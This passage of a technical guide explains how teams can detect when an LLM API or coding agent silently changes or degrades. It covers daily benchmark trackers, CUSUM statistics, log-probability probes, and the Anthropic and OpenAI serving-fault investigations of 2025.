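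Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models on the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API but 7.4 on the website, where OpenAI may add its own instructions and safety filters. A team should therefore test an agent through the same interface its customers use.

### A daily test of Claude Code

Every day, MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with some faulty tasks. It runs them in Anthropic's own command-line program instead of a separate test harness. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best available model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* notes that the dashboard also shows tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls, which can reveal that an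 agent is using more resources to get the same score.

In late January 2026, the tracker reported that Claude Code had passed 54% of 655 trials over the past 30 days, a statistically significant drop from its baseline of 58%. Many commenters on Hacker News took this as proof that Anthropic was secretly saving money by serving a weaker model. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, replied that the company had found a fault introduced in the harness on January 26 and had rolled it back on January 28, according to the copy of the discussion on frontpage.

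The tracker's alarm may have had little to do with the fault at Anthropic. The fault lasted for at most three daily tests, or 150 of the 655 trials. To lower the overall pass rate by 4 points on its own, it would have had to cut the rate on those days by about 17 points, to around 41%. A drop that large is possible, but it would probably have set off the tracker's daily alarm, which required a change of about 14 points. A smaller drop on those days would explain only part of the 4-point fall.

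Because the tracker uses each new release of Claude Code, it cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the harness. Several commenters asked for a series with a fixed version. That would isolate the model, but it would have missed the January fault, which was in the harness. A team with the resources to run both series can check whether their scores fall at the same time.

### Three readings of the same four points

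If 58% of trials succeed and all trials are independent, the binomial standard error of one day's score, based on 50 trials, is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7 percentage points. For the monthly score, based on 655 trials, it is 1.9 points. A single day's score is therefore almost useless for detecting a fall of 4 points, while the monthly score is just about precise enough if nothing else is uncertain.

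The baseline is uncertain too. The tracker put a 95% interval around one pass rate and checked whether the other fell outside it. A commenter, crazygringo, objected that this treats one rate as exact, when a test should use the uncertainty of the difference between them. If the 58% had come from another 655 trials, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points. MarginLab would have needed a baseline of more than 5,000 trials, or over 100 days of testing, for a 4-point fall to be significant at the usual 5% level.

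But if the same 50 tasks recur every day, the only noise left comes from rerunning them. For one agent in the 120 repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, that noise was about half the binomial figure. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Standard error of the change | Chance of a gap of 4 points or more if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is exactly 58% | 1.9 points | 4% |
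| The baseline also comes from 655 trials | 2.7 points | 14% |
| The baseline comes from 655 trials, and recurring tasks halve the noise | 1.4 points | 0.4% |

MarginLab could settle much of this by measuring how much the daily scores varied during a quiet period instead of relying on a formula. That measurement would also capture anything that affects all of a day's trials at once. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, pointed out in the frontpage discussion that overloaded servers could change the score. Another commenter replied that a tracker should detect this, since overloaded servers affect customers too. Both are right, which is another reason to record timeouts separately from wrong answers.

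Even a correct test gives false alarms if a team applies it often enough. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a team that compares each day's score with the baseline has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The risk grows more slowly if the team instead adds each new batch of trials to a running average and tests that average, because the average changes slowly. The chance of a false alarm still rises to about 25% by the twentieth test.

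MarginLab checked daily, weekly and monthly results, any of which could raise an alarm. Publicity made the problem worse because people share a tracker's page when it shows a decline. A reader who first sees the page on Hacker News is therefore probably seeing the series at one of its lowest points.

### Control charts and running sums

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the *control chart* to deal with the same problem in factories. It plots each new measurement against a baseline with a limit on either side, usually three standard errors away. For 50 trials a day and a baseline of 58%, the limits are 37% and 79%. An unchanged agent would fall below the lower limit only about once every two years. But if its true success rate dropped to 48%, it would take 17 days on average for a daily result to fall below that limit.

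The control chart is slow because it forgets. Five mediocre days in a row are good evidence of a decline, but the chart judges each one separately. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the shortfalls together. This method is called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. If b is the baseline and x<sub>t</sub> is the score on day t, the running sum is

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (b - x_t) - k\bigr)$$

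The method subtracts a small allowance, k, each day so that ordinary bad luck does not build up. Teams often set k to half the decline they want to detect. The sum restarts at zero whenever it would go below zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later decline. The method raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit.

Suppose the baseline is 58%, the allowance is 5 points and the limit is 25 points.

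| Day | Score | Shortfall from 58% | Shortfall minus 5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −2 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 46% | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 50% | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 54% | 4 | −1 | 10 |
| 6 | 46% | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| 7 | 46% | 12 | 7 | 24 |
| 8 | 48% | 10 | 5 | 29 |

The alarm comes on day 8, although no single day was more than 12 points below the baseline.

The limit and allowance determine how quickly a team learns of a decline and how often it investigates a false alarm. The next table gives approximate averages for 50 independent trials a day and a true baseline of 58%, counting only alarms for declines.

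| Rule for raising an alarm | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 10-point fall | Time to detect a 4-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day at 44% or lower | 1 month | 3 days | 10 days |
| One day at 36% or lower | 2 years | 17 days | 4 months |
| CUSUM, allowance 5, limit 15 | 3 months | 4 days | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM, allowance 5, limit 25 | 2 years | 6 days | 5 weeks |
| CUSUM, allowance 2, limit 52 | 2 years | 7 days | 3½ weeks |

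The first rule is close to MarginLab's daily test. It is quick, but a team using it would investigate a false alarm every month. CUSUM finds a 10-point fall about three times as fast as the three-standard-error chart, with the same rate of false alarms. None of these rules would reliably catch a fault that lasted only from January 26 to 28 unless it was severe.

These figures also depend on an accurate baseline. If a team believes the success rate is 58% when it is really 56%, the fourth rule will raise a false alarm about every five months instead of every two years. The team therefore needs a long initial test period, and it should measure a new baseline whenever it deliberately switches to another model.

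Another public tracker, AI Stupid Level, already uses a running-sum method. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes Page–Hinkley detectors, which are closely related to CUSUM, for separate tests of coding, reasoning and tool use. With 74 to 76 days of history, none of the three had detected a sustained decline in Claude Opus 5. A typical Page–Hinkley detector compares each score with the average of the series so far, so it needs no fixed baseline. But a slow decline also lowers that average, which makes the decline harder to detect.

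### What daily testing costs

MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API rates, or $2 to $3 per trial. It used a $200-a-month subscription instead. Press recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would reduce the standard error of a day's score to about 1 point, enough to detect a 4-point fall almost immediately, but it would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at API rates.

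A monitor is also useful only if someone keeps paying for it. DailyBench, another public project that re-tested models, stopped after 40 days. At 50 trials a day, that would be long enough to estimate a baseline with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but would leave no later results to compare with the baseline.

A cheaper plan is to use a small daily test to trigger a larger one. With the third rule in the table, a team would get a false alarm about every three months. After each alarm, it could run 500 new trials for $1,000 to $1,500 at MarginLab's rates. The standard error would be about 2 points, small enough to show clearly whether a 10-point fall was real. The decision should rest on the new trials alone, because the scores that set off an alarm are probably lower than the agent's true success rate.

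The team can save even more by choosing tasks that the agent nearly always completes. At a success rate of 98%, the standard error for 50 trials is 2 points, compared with 7 at 58%. If the team raises an alarm whenever the agent fails five or more of its 50 tasks in a day, an unchanged agent will cause a false alarm about once every ten months. If the success rate falls to 88%, the alarm has a 73% chance of going off on the first day, whereas the control chart for harder tasks takes an average of 17 days to detect a fall of the same size.

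Some faults affect only hard tasks, so the shop could run its easy tasks every day and a harder set once a week.

Time of day also matters, because a test run at 4 a.m. can miss problems that occur at noon. Spreading the 50 trials over 24 hours gives a fairer average at no extra cost, but leaves too few trials in each hour to judge the hours separately. Some commenters suggested using several accounts, in case the provider was testing a new feature on only some customers. A team that only needs to know whether the model behind an API has changed, and not whether its agent has become worse, can measure the model's output probabilities for far less than the price of a coding task.

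## Detecting that a model behind an API has changed: hourly probes of 189 endpoints

Testing a coding agent daily is expensive because the agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. A team that only wants to know whether the model behind an API has changed can request a single token instead. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an *endpoint* is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this costs 14 cents a year per endpoint.

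### Log probabilities

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. A *log probability* is the natural logarithm of this probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 10% becomes −2.30. On request, some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the token picked. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did this.

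Log probabilities carry far more information than the tokens themselves. Suppose the probability of the token "X" rises from 20% to 26%. A team that only counted how often "X" appeared would need about 770 requests before the change and 770 after it to detect the change with 80% power. With log probabilities, a few requests are enough, because every reply includes the probability. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of changes in batch size, so the team needs a statistical test to compare them.

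### From the prompt "x" to a p-value

The team sends "x" several times in each of two periods and asks for one token each time. For every token listed in the replies, it averages the log probabilities within each period. If a reply leaves out a token because it was not among the likeliest, the team fills in the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two periods over all n tokens, where ā<sub>i</sub> is the average for token i:

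$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here is a made-up example with three tokens and four requests a day.

| Token | Monday's replies | Average | Tuesday's replies | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y" | −0.70, −0.68, −0.71, −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.81, −0.78, −0.80, −0.81 | −0.80 | 0.11 |
| "X" | −1.60, −1.63, −1.58, −1.63 | −1.61 | −1.34, −1.37, −1.33, −1.36 | −1.35 | 0.26 |
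| "=" | −2.31, −2.28, −2.33, −2.28 | −2.30 | −2.40, −2.43, −2.39, −2.42 | −2.41 | 0.11 |

S is (0.11 + 0.26 + 0.11)/3, or 0.16. The team uses a *permutation test* to check whether chance could produce a value this large. If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the eight replies into two groups of four should give a similar S. There are 70 ways to divide them, and one that groups the first two replies from each day together gives an S of only 0.005. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.16, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. With more replies there are too many divisions to try them all, so a computer tries a random sample.

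### How small a change the test can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It creates 58 altered variants of a model. Some variants get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, and others have random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants.

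They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One measures changes in accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of text. Each test used ten samples per prompt from the original model and ten from the variant. The detection score is an AUC, here the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

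| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours.

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it is not certain which is more accurate overall. Their prices clearly differ, and log-probability tracking did much better on the smallest changes. It reached a score of 0.9 when a variant had lost only about 0.1% of its weights. To reach that score, the algebra questions needed a loss of about 6%, and Model Equality Testing needed a loss of half. Log-probability tracking could even detect a single training step on one conversation.

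### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The 189 real endpoints belonged to ten providers, and the researchers collected more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive hourly replies with the 24 before them, moving both windows forward an hour at a time. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

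This rule is very strict. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the example above, with an S of 0.16, would not have counted. The TinyChange scores are therefore a poor guide to what the field study could detect, and the study probably missed many small changes.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the original weights. Most of the sample was open-weight, but that does not seem to explain the whole difference. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure were the closed ones, closed models had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year and open-weight models about 1.1. Not all the changes were independent, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint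 for the same model.

The researchers had no record of when the providers had actually changed something. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. With such a strict threshold, random fluctuation is unlikely to explain most of the 37, but nobody outside the companies can confirm them. There were no alarms on the 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation, which shows only that no change was large enough to cross the threshold.

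The method also depends on the provider accepting one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

### When an API returns only text

Where an API does not offer log probabilities, a team can compare the output text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions of the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights run on their own machine or the same API at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two completions have the same character or token. If the API still serves the reference model, its completions should match the reference completions about as well as the reference completions match each other. A permutation test again determines whether any difference between these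 two rates of matching is larger than chance would produce.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1, but the cost adds up if a team repeats it every hour. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing it does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

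*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no log probabilities and costs little more than tracking them. It finds prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes responds to such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. With five such prompts and three requests for each, the method scored 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

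The researchers used it on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. This time they had some outside confirmation, because one of the changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, the provider had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

### One model name, many configurations

Providers document some of the changes they make to the model behind a fixed name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months, all listed in DeepSeek's release notes. But only two of the nine providers examined in the paper publish a central list showing which dated version each alias currently refers to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it described in its safety evaluations.

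OpenAI's API has offered a partial substitute, a label called "system_fingerprint" that comes with each response and is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded the label on 69,600 responses between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt, from the same account and with the same settings, to six model names, four of them dated snapshots. A GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024 returned the fewest different labels, 37, while the alias "gpt-4.1" returned 223. No label accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

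Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name does not refer to one stable configuration. The data support that, but they do not show that OpenAI kept changing the models. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the label depends on, and the same weights might produce a different label when a request goes to a different group of servers. The dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" returned 129 labels in those two months. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked its log probabilities from June to December 2025 and found no change that crossed their threshold. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but many label changes probably make little difference to the output.

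The label would also be a poor alarm, because two responses chosen at random from those recorded under the same name would have different labels more than 80% of the time. OpenAI has since deprecated the label, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

### Why the output changed, and whether it got worse

An alarm from any of these tests shows that the output has changed, but not why. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that compares samples of short answers every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A similar alarm at Together AI was due to a change of model. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the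 tokens changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changing a setting can trigger their test even when the model is the same.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the agent has become worse. One step of training on one conversation is enough to trigger a sensitive detector, but customers are unlikely to notice the change. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both got nearly everything wrong in different ways.

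Kaplan found a clear example of the same problem inside a model. Training Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice shifted an internal measurement associated with power-seeking, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful advice added. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not behave in a more self-interested way. The measurement responded to training in general, so a shift on its own was not evidence of harm.

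To find out whether behaviour has become worse, a team has to measure the behaviour it cares about and know how precise the measurement is. Kaplan's drift instrument measures traits such as self-interest, using 30 questions in six wordings each. A null test of the instrument compared two samples from each of 40 unchanged configurations. For self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

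Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the instrument would detect with 80% power. On self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. When the instrument detected no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed, which for one comparison was 3 points in either direction.

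Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. An API customer usually cannot choose the server, so changes smaller than about 3 points may be impossible to interpret.

### Using an alarm to start the regression suite

A cheap detector and an expensive quality test work well together. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running their detector often and investigating more closely when it finds a change.

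Suppose the online shop probes its model every hour and gets an alarm. It sends a few more probes to confirm that the change has lasted and checks the provider's changelog. Then it runs its 50 regression tasks three times each, which is enough to detect a fall in the agent's success rate from 98% to 90%.

At $0.10 per conversation, the 150 trials cost $15. The field study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the follow-up found the equivalent of about 2.4. At either rate, the shop would spend less than $40 a year on triggered runs, compared with about $1,800 for running the suite daily.

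The plan fails if the detector raises alarms constantly. In November 2025, nearly every check that Leshin and colleagues' monitor ran on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm. A team with such a provider needs a higher alarm threshold or a steadier provider.

The shop still has to run the suite on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because the probe goes directly to the API and bypasses the shop's own prompt, tools and code. The three faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were all in the harness, so a probe of the model would have missed them. A one-token probe can also miss changes at the provider. If the provider makes answers shorter by favouring the token that ends them, the first token may stay the same. Log probabilities also wouldn't reveal a fault in how the software picks a token after the model computes them, although comparing text might.

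The two results together tell the shop where to look first:

| Probe | Regression suite | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Worse | Contact the provider, and test another version or provider |
| Changed | No clear loss | Keep the agent running, and read some live conversations for problems the suite does not cover |
| Unchanged | Worse | Check the shop's own harness, tools and grader, then changes that the probe cannot detect |
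| Unchanged | No clear loss | Continue as before, and watch for input drift |

The first row does not prove that the provider's change caused the loss, because the shop may have changed something in the same week. To help separate the two causes, the shop can run the suite with its current harness on an older pinned version, or on the same open-weight model from another provider, if either is available.

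Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division for regulation. They would require a provider to update its documentation when a model's output drifts beyond a set threshold, but to repeat its safety evaluations only if the model's capabilities or refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears. The shop can afford to be stricter because its re-evaluation costs $15.

After a confirmed change, the shop should give the probe a new baseline so that the probe doesn't keep reporting the same event, but should leave the suite's baseline as it is. The shop may also have to recheck its grader. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that guarantees from an earlier calibration may no longer hold after such a change.

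## Faults in how a model is served: Claude in August and September 2025, Codex in October 2025

A provider can make a model's output worse without changing its weights, and the decline may affect only a small share of requests. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated weeks of complaints about declining quality. Anthropic found three faults in the software that serves Claude. OpenAI found several small problems with its coding agent, Codex, but no large one. Neither company's routine measurements had shown a clear decline, and both relied heavily on users' reports to find the faults.

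### Three faults on Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Unlike the three changes to the Claude Code harness that Anthropic traced in spring 2026, these faults affected customers who used the models directly.

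| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5, worse from August 29 | From September 4; on Vertex AI by September 16, on Bedrock later |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

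The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, where they got worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused many more to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Bedrock, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

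A faulty configuration on the TPU servers caused the corruption. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the software dropped it. Anthropic added a workaround, which it removed on August 26, 2025, when it released code that eliminated the mismatch.

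The workaround had also been hiding a fault in *approximate top-k*, a fast operation for finding the likeliest tokens. Its mistakes are supposed to affect only the least likely ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 97% probability as the next word. If the software drops "Paris", the next word has to come from the alternatives that share the remaining 3%.

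The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one. It warned that the fix might slightly change which unlikely tokens the software can select, so a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

Anthropic took more than two weeks to work all this out. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse output from Opus 4.1 to one software rollout. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about worse output often turn out to be unfounded. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two more faults as resolved, but three days later the company found that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

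### How an average hides a fault in 0.8% of requests

If a fault affects a share r of trials and lowers their success rate by d points, the overall rate falls by r × d points. Since d cannot exceed 100, a fault in 0.8% of trials can lower the overall rate by at most 0.8 points. With a spread of 1.5 points between runs, the sample-size formula gives 56 runs of each version to detect a drop of that size. On a 500-task benchmark, that is 56,000 trials in total.

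Few faults make every affected trial fail. The table also shows a milder fault that costs affected trials 20 points.

| Share of trials affected | Largest possible fall in the average | Runs of each version | Fall if affected trials lose 20 points | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8 points | 56 | 0.16 points | about 1,400 |
| 16% | 16 points | 1 | 3.2 points | 4 |
| 100% | 100 points | 1 | 20 points | 1 |

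In the last row, the team sends all its tests to the faulty servers.

An agent may send 50 requests in one trial. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a third of the trials would include at least one bad response. The average could then fall by more than 0.8 points, but only if a single bad response often ruined a trial. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

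### Why some users suffered much more than others

Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 100 messages each, and 0.8% of all messages go to a bad server. If the routing picks a server independently for each message, about 550 conversations will contain at least one bad response, usually one or two. If each conversation stays on one server, eight conversations will get only bad responses and the other 992 will be unaffected.

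The average share of bad responses is the same in both cases, but an agent has little chance to recover when every response is bad. Some customers see a serious decline while others see nothing wrong, so their reports seem to contradict each other. The figure of 30% of Claude Code users doesn't show this difference either, because it counts a user who got one bad message the same as a user whose whole session went badly.

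A team can look for users who have several failures in a row. If 2% of conversations normally fail, the chance that an unaffected user's next three conversations all fail is about 1 in 125,000. For a user stuck on a server where half of all conversations fail, it is 1 in 8. Some users ask harder questions, which also produces runs of failures, so the team should compare the number of runs with the number in a normal month.

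### Results by server, hardware and customer

Suppose the online shop ran its own model on its own servers and handled 100,000 conversations a month. Healthy servers succeed in 90% of their conversations, and a faulty group that handles 0.8% of the traffic succeeds in 70%. The overall success rate is 89.84%, down 0.16 points from the previous month. That drop is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But the success rate for the 800 conversations on the faulty servers is 20 points below the rest, a gap of 12 standard errors.

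*Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes the same approach in A/B tests. If a new feature can affect only a few users, analysts compare only those users, then multiply the effect by those users' share of the traffic to estimate the overall effect.

A team can break down its results only by details it has recorded. An Anthropic customer cannot see which server answered a request, but can record the platform, region, model name and time. The corruption and the compiler fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a customer who ran the same tasks on either platform and through Anthropic's own API might have noticed a difference.

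Healthy hardware can also produce different scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of one model's score across the combinations was 9 points on a short mathematics competition, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, most of the variation disappeared. A single low score on one type of chip is therefore weak evidence that the chip is at fault. The team has to repeat the test on each type and correct for the number of groups it compares.

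### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to its servers, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. Anthropic says these evaluations did not capture the decline users reported and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

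Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Testing in production is particularly important for catching the routing fault, because tests sent directly to a healthy server cannot detect errors in routing customers' requests.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected to the "apparent absence of unit tests" and to a plan that relied on more evaluations. Hearn has a point, because a unit test could give the approximate top-k operation lists of numbers and check that it always returns the largest, without running a language model. But Anthropic's example of the fault gives correct results on ordinary processors, so the test would have had to run on TPUs with the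 batch sizes and configurations used for customers' requests.

Simple counts can also find rare faults that barely change a pass rate. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. Suppose one English answer in 100,000 normally contains a stray Thai character, and a fault raises that to one in 1,000. A check of 5,000 answers would find at least one example 99% of the time if the fault is present and 5% of the time if it is not. The same fault could lower a pass rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A count of short requests arriving at the long-context servers would probably have exposed the routing fault without anyone grading an answer.

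### Codex: several small causes

In September and October 2025, more and more users complained that Codex had become worse around the launch of its new model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI did not immediately see a decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

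OpenAI first updated the feedback command so that engineers could trace a problem conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The engineers began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the version of Codex that customers used. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible configurations.

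OpenAI's engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines. They also built statistical models of how hourly user retention varied with the hardware, server cluster, software version, time of day, subscription plan and other factors. Retention alone could be misleading, since people who work at certain hours or pay for certain plans may be more likely to stay regardless of the hardware. But the retention data gave some support to the evaluation results, and OpenAI removed the older machines.

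Another problem came from compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context and continues from the summary. More sessions were using it, and evaluations showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. OpenAI changed the process to avoid summarising summaries and added a warning for users.

The team also found a bug in *constrained sampling*, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believes it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A user would notice the switch immediately, but even if every affected session had failed, detecting the change in an average pass rate would take more than 560 runs of each version at a spread of 1.5 points.

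### Separating input drift from a change in the agent

OpenAI looked for a change in the agent by evaluating every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward, along with the prompt changes from the previous two months. The tasks stayed the same, so a lower score would have suggested a fault in the software. The evaluations showed no drop in scores from either. OpenAI then looked at usage and found that the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, but users were connecting more external tools. Tibo recommends simpler setups, based on OpenAI's evaluations.

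A Codex user could therefore get worse results in October than in August even if the software handled identical requests equally well. Compaction falls partly into both categories, because users chose to continue long sessions but OpenAI built the feature that encouraged them to. OpenAI does not say what share of the complaints each cause explains.

A team can estimate the two parts by dividing its conversations into types. If w<sub>g</sub> is the share of conversations of type g and p<sub>g</sub> is their success rate, and a prime marks the later period, the change in the average is

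$$\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,p_g \;+\; \sum_g w'_g\,(p'_g-p_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of a change in the mix of requests, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changes in the success rate on each type of request. Suppose gifts without a receipt make up 10% of the shop's return requests in December and 30% in January. The agent succeeds at 90% of ordinary returns in both months, but its success rate on these gifts falls from 75% to 70%.

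| | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 90% of requests, 90% succeed | 70% of requests, 90% succeed |
| Gifts without a receipt | 10% of requests, 75% succeed | 30% of requests, 70% succeed |
| Overall success rate | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The change in the mix of requests accounts for 3 points of the 4.5-point fall, and the lower success rate on gifts accounts for the other 1.5. Those 1.5 points could still be input drift if January's gift returns were harder than December's. The shop can check this by running December's gift tasks again on the January agent. If they succeed as often as before, the requests have probably become harder. The shop should also add January's requests to its suite, since customers now make them often.

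### What the negative results are worth

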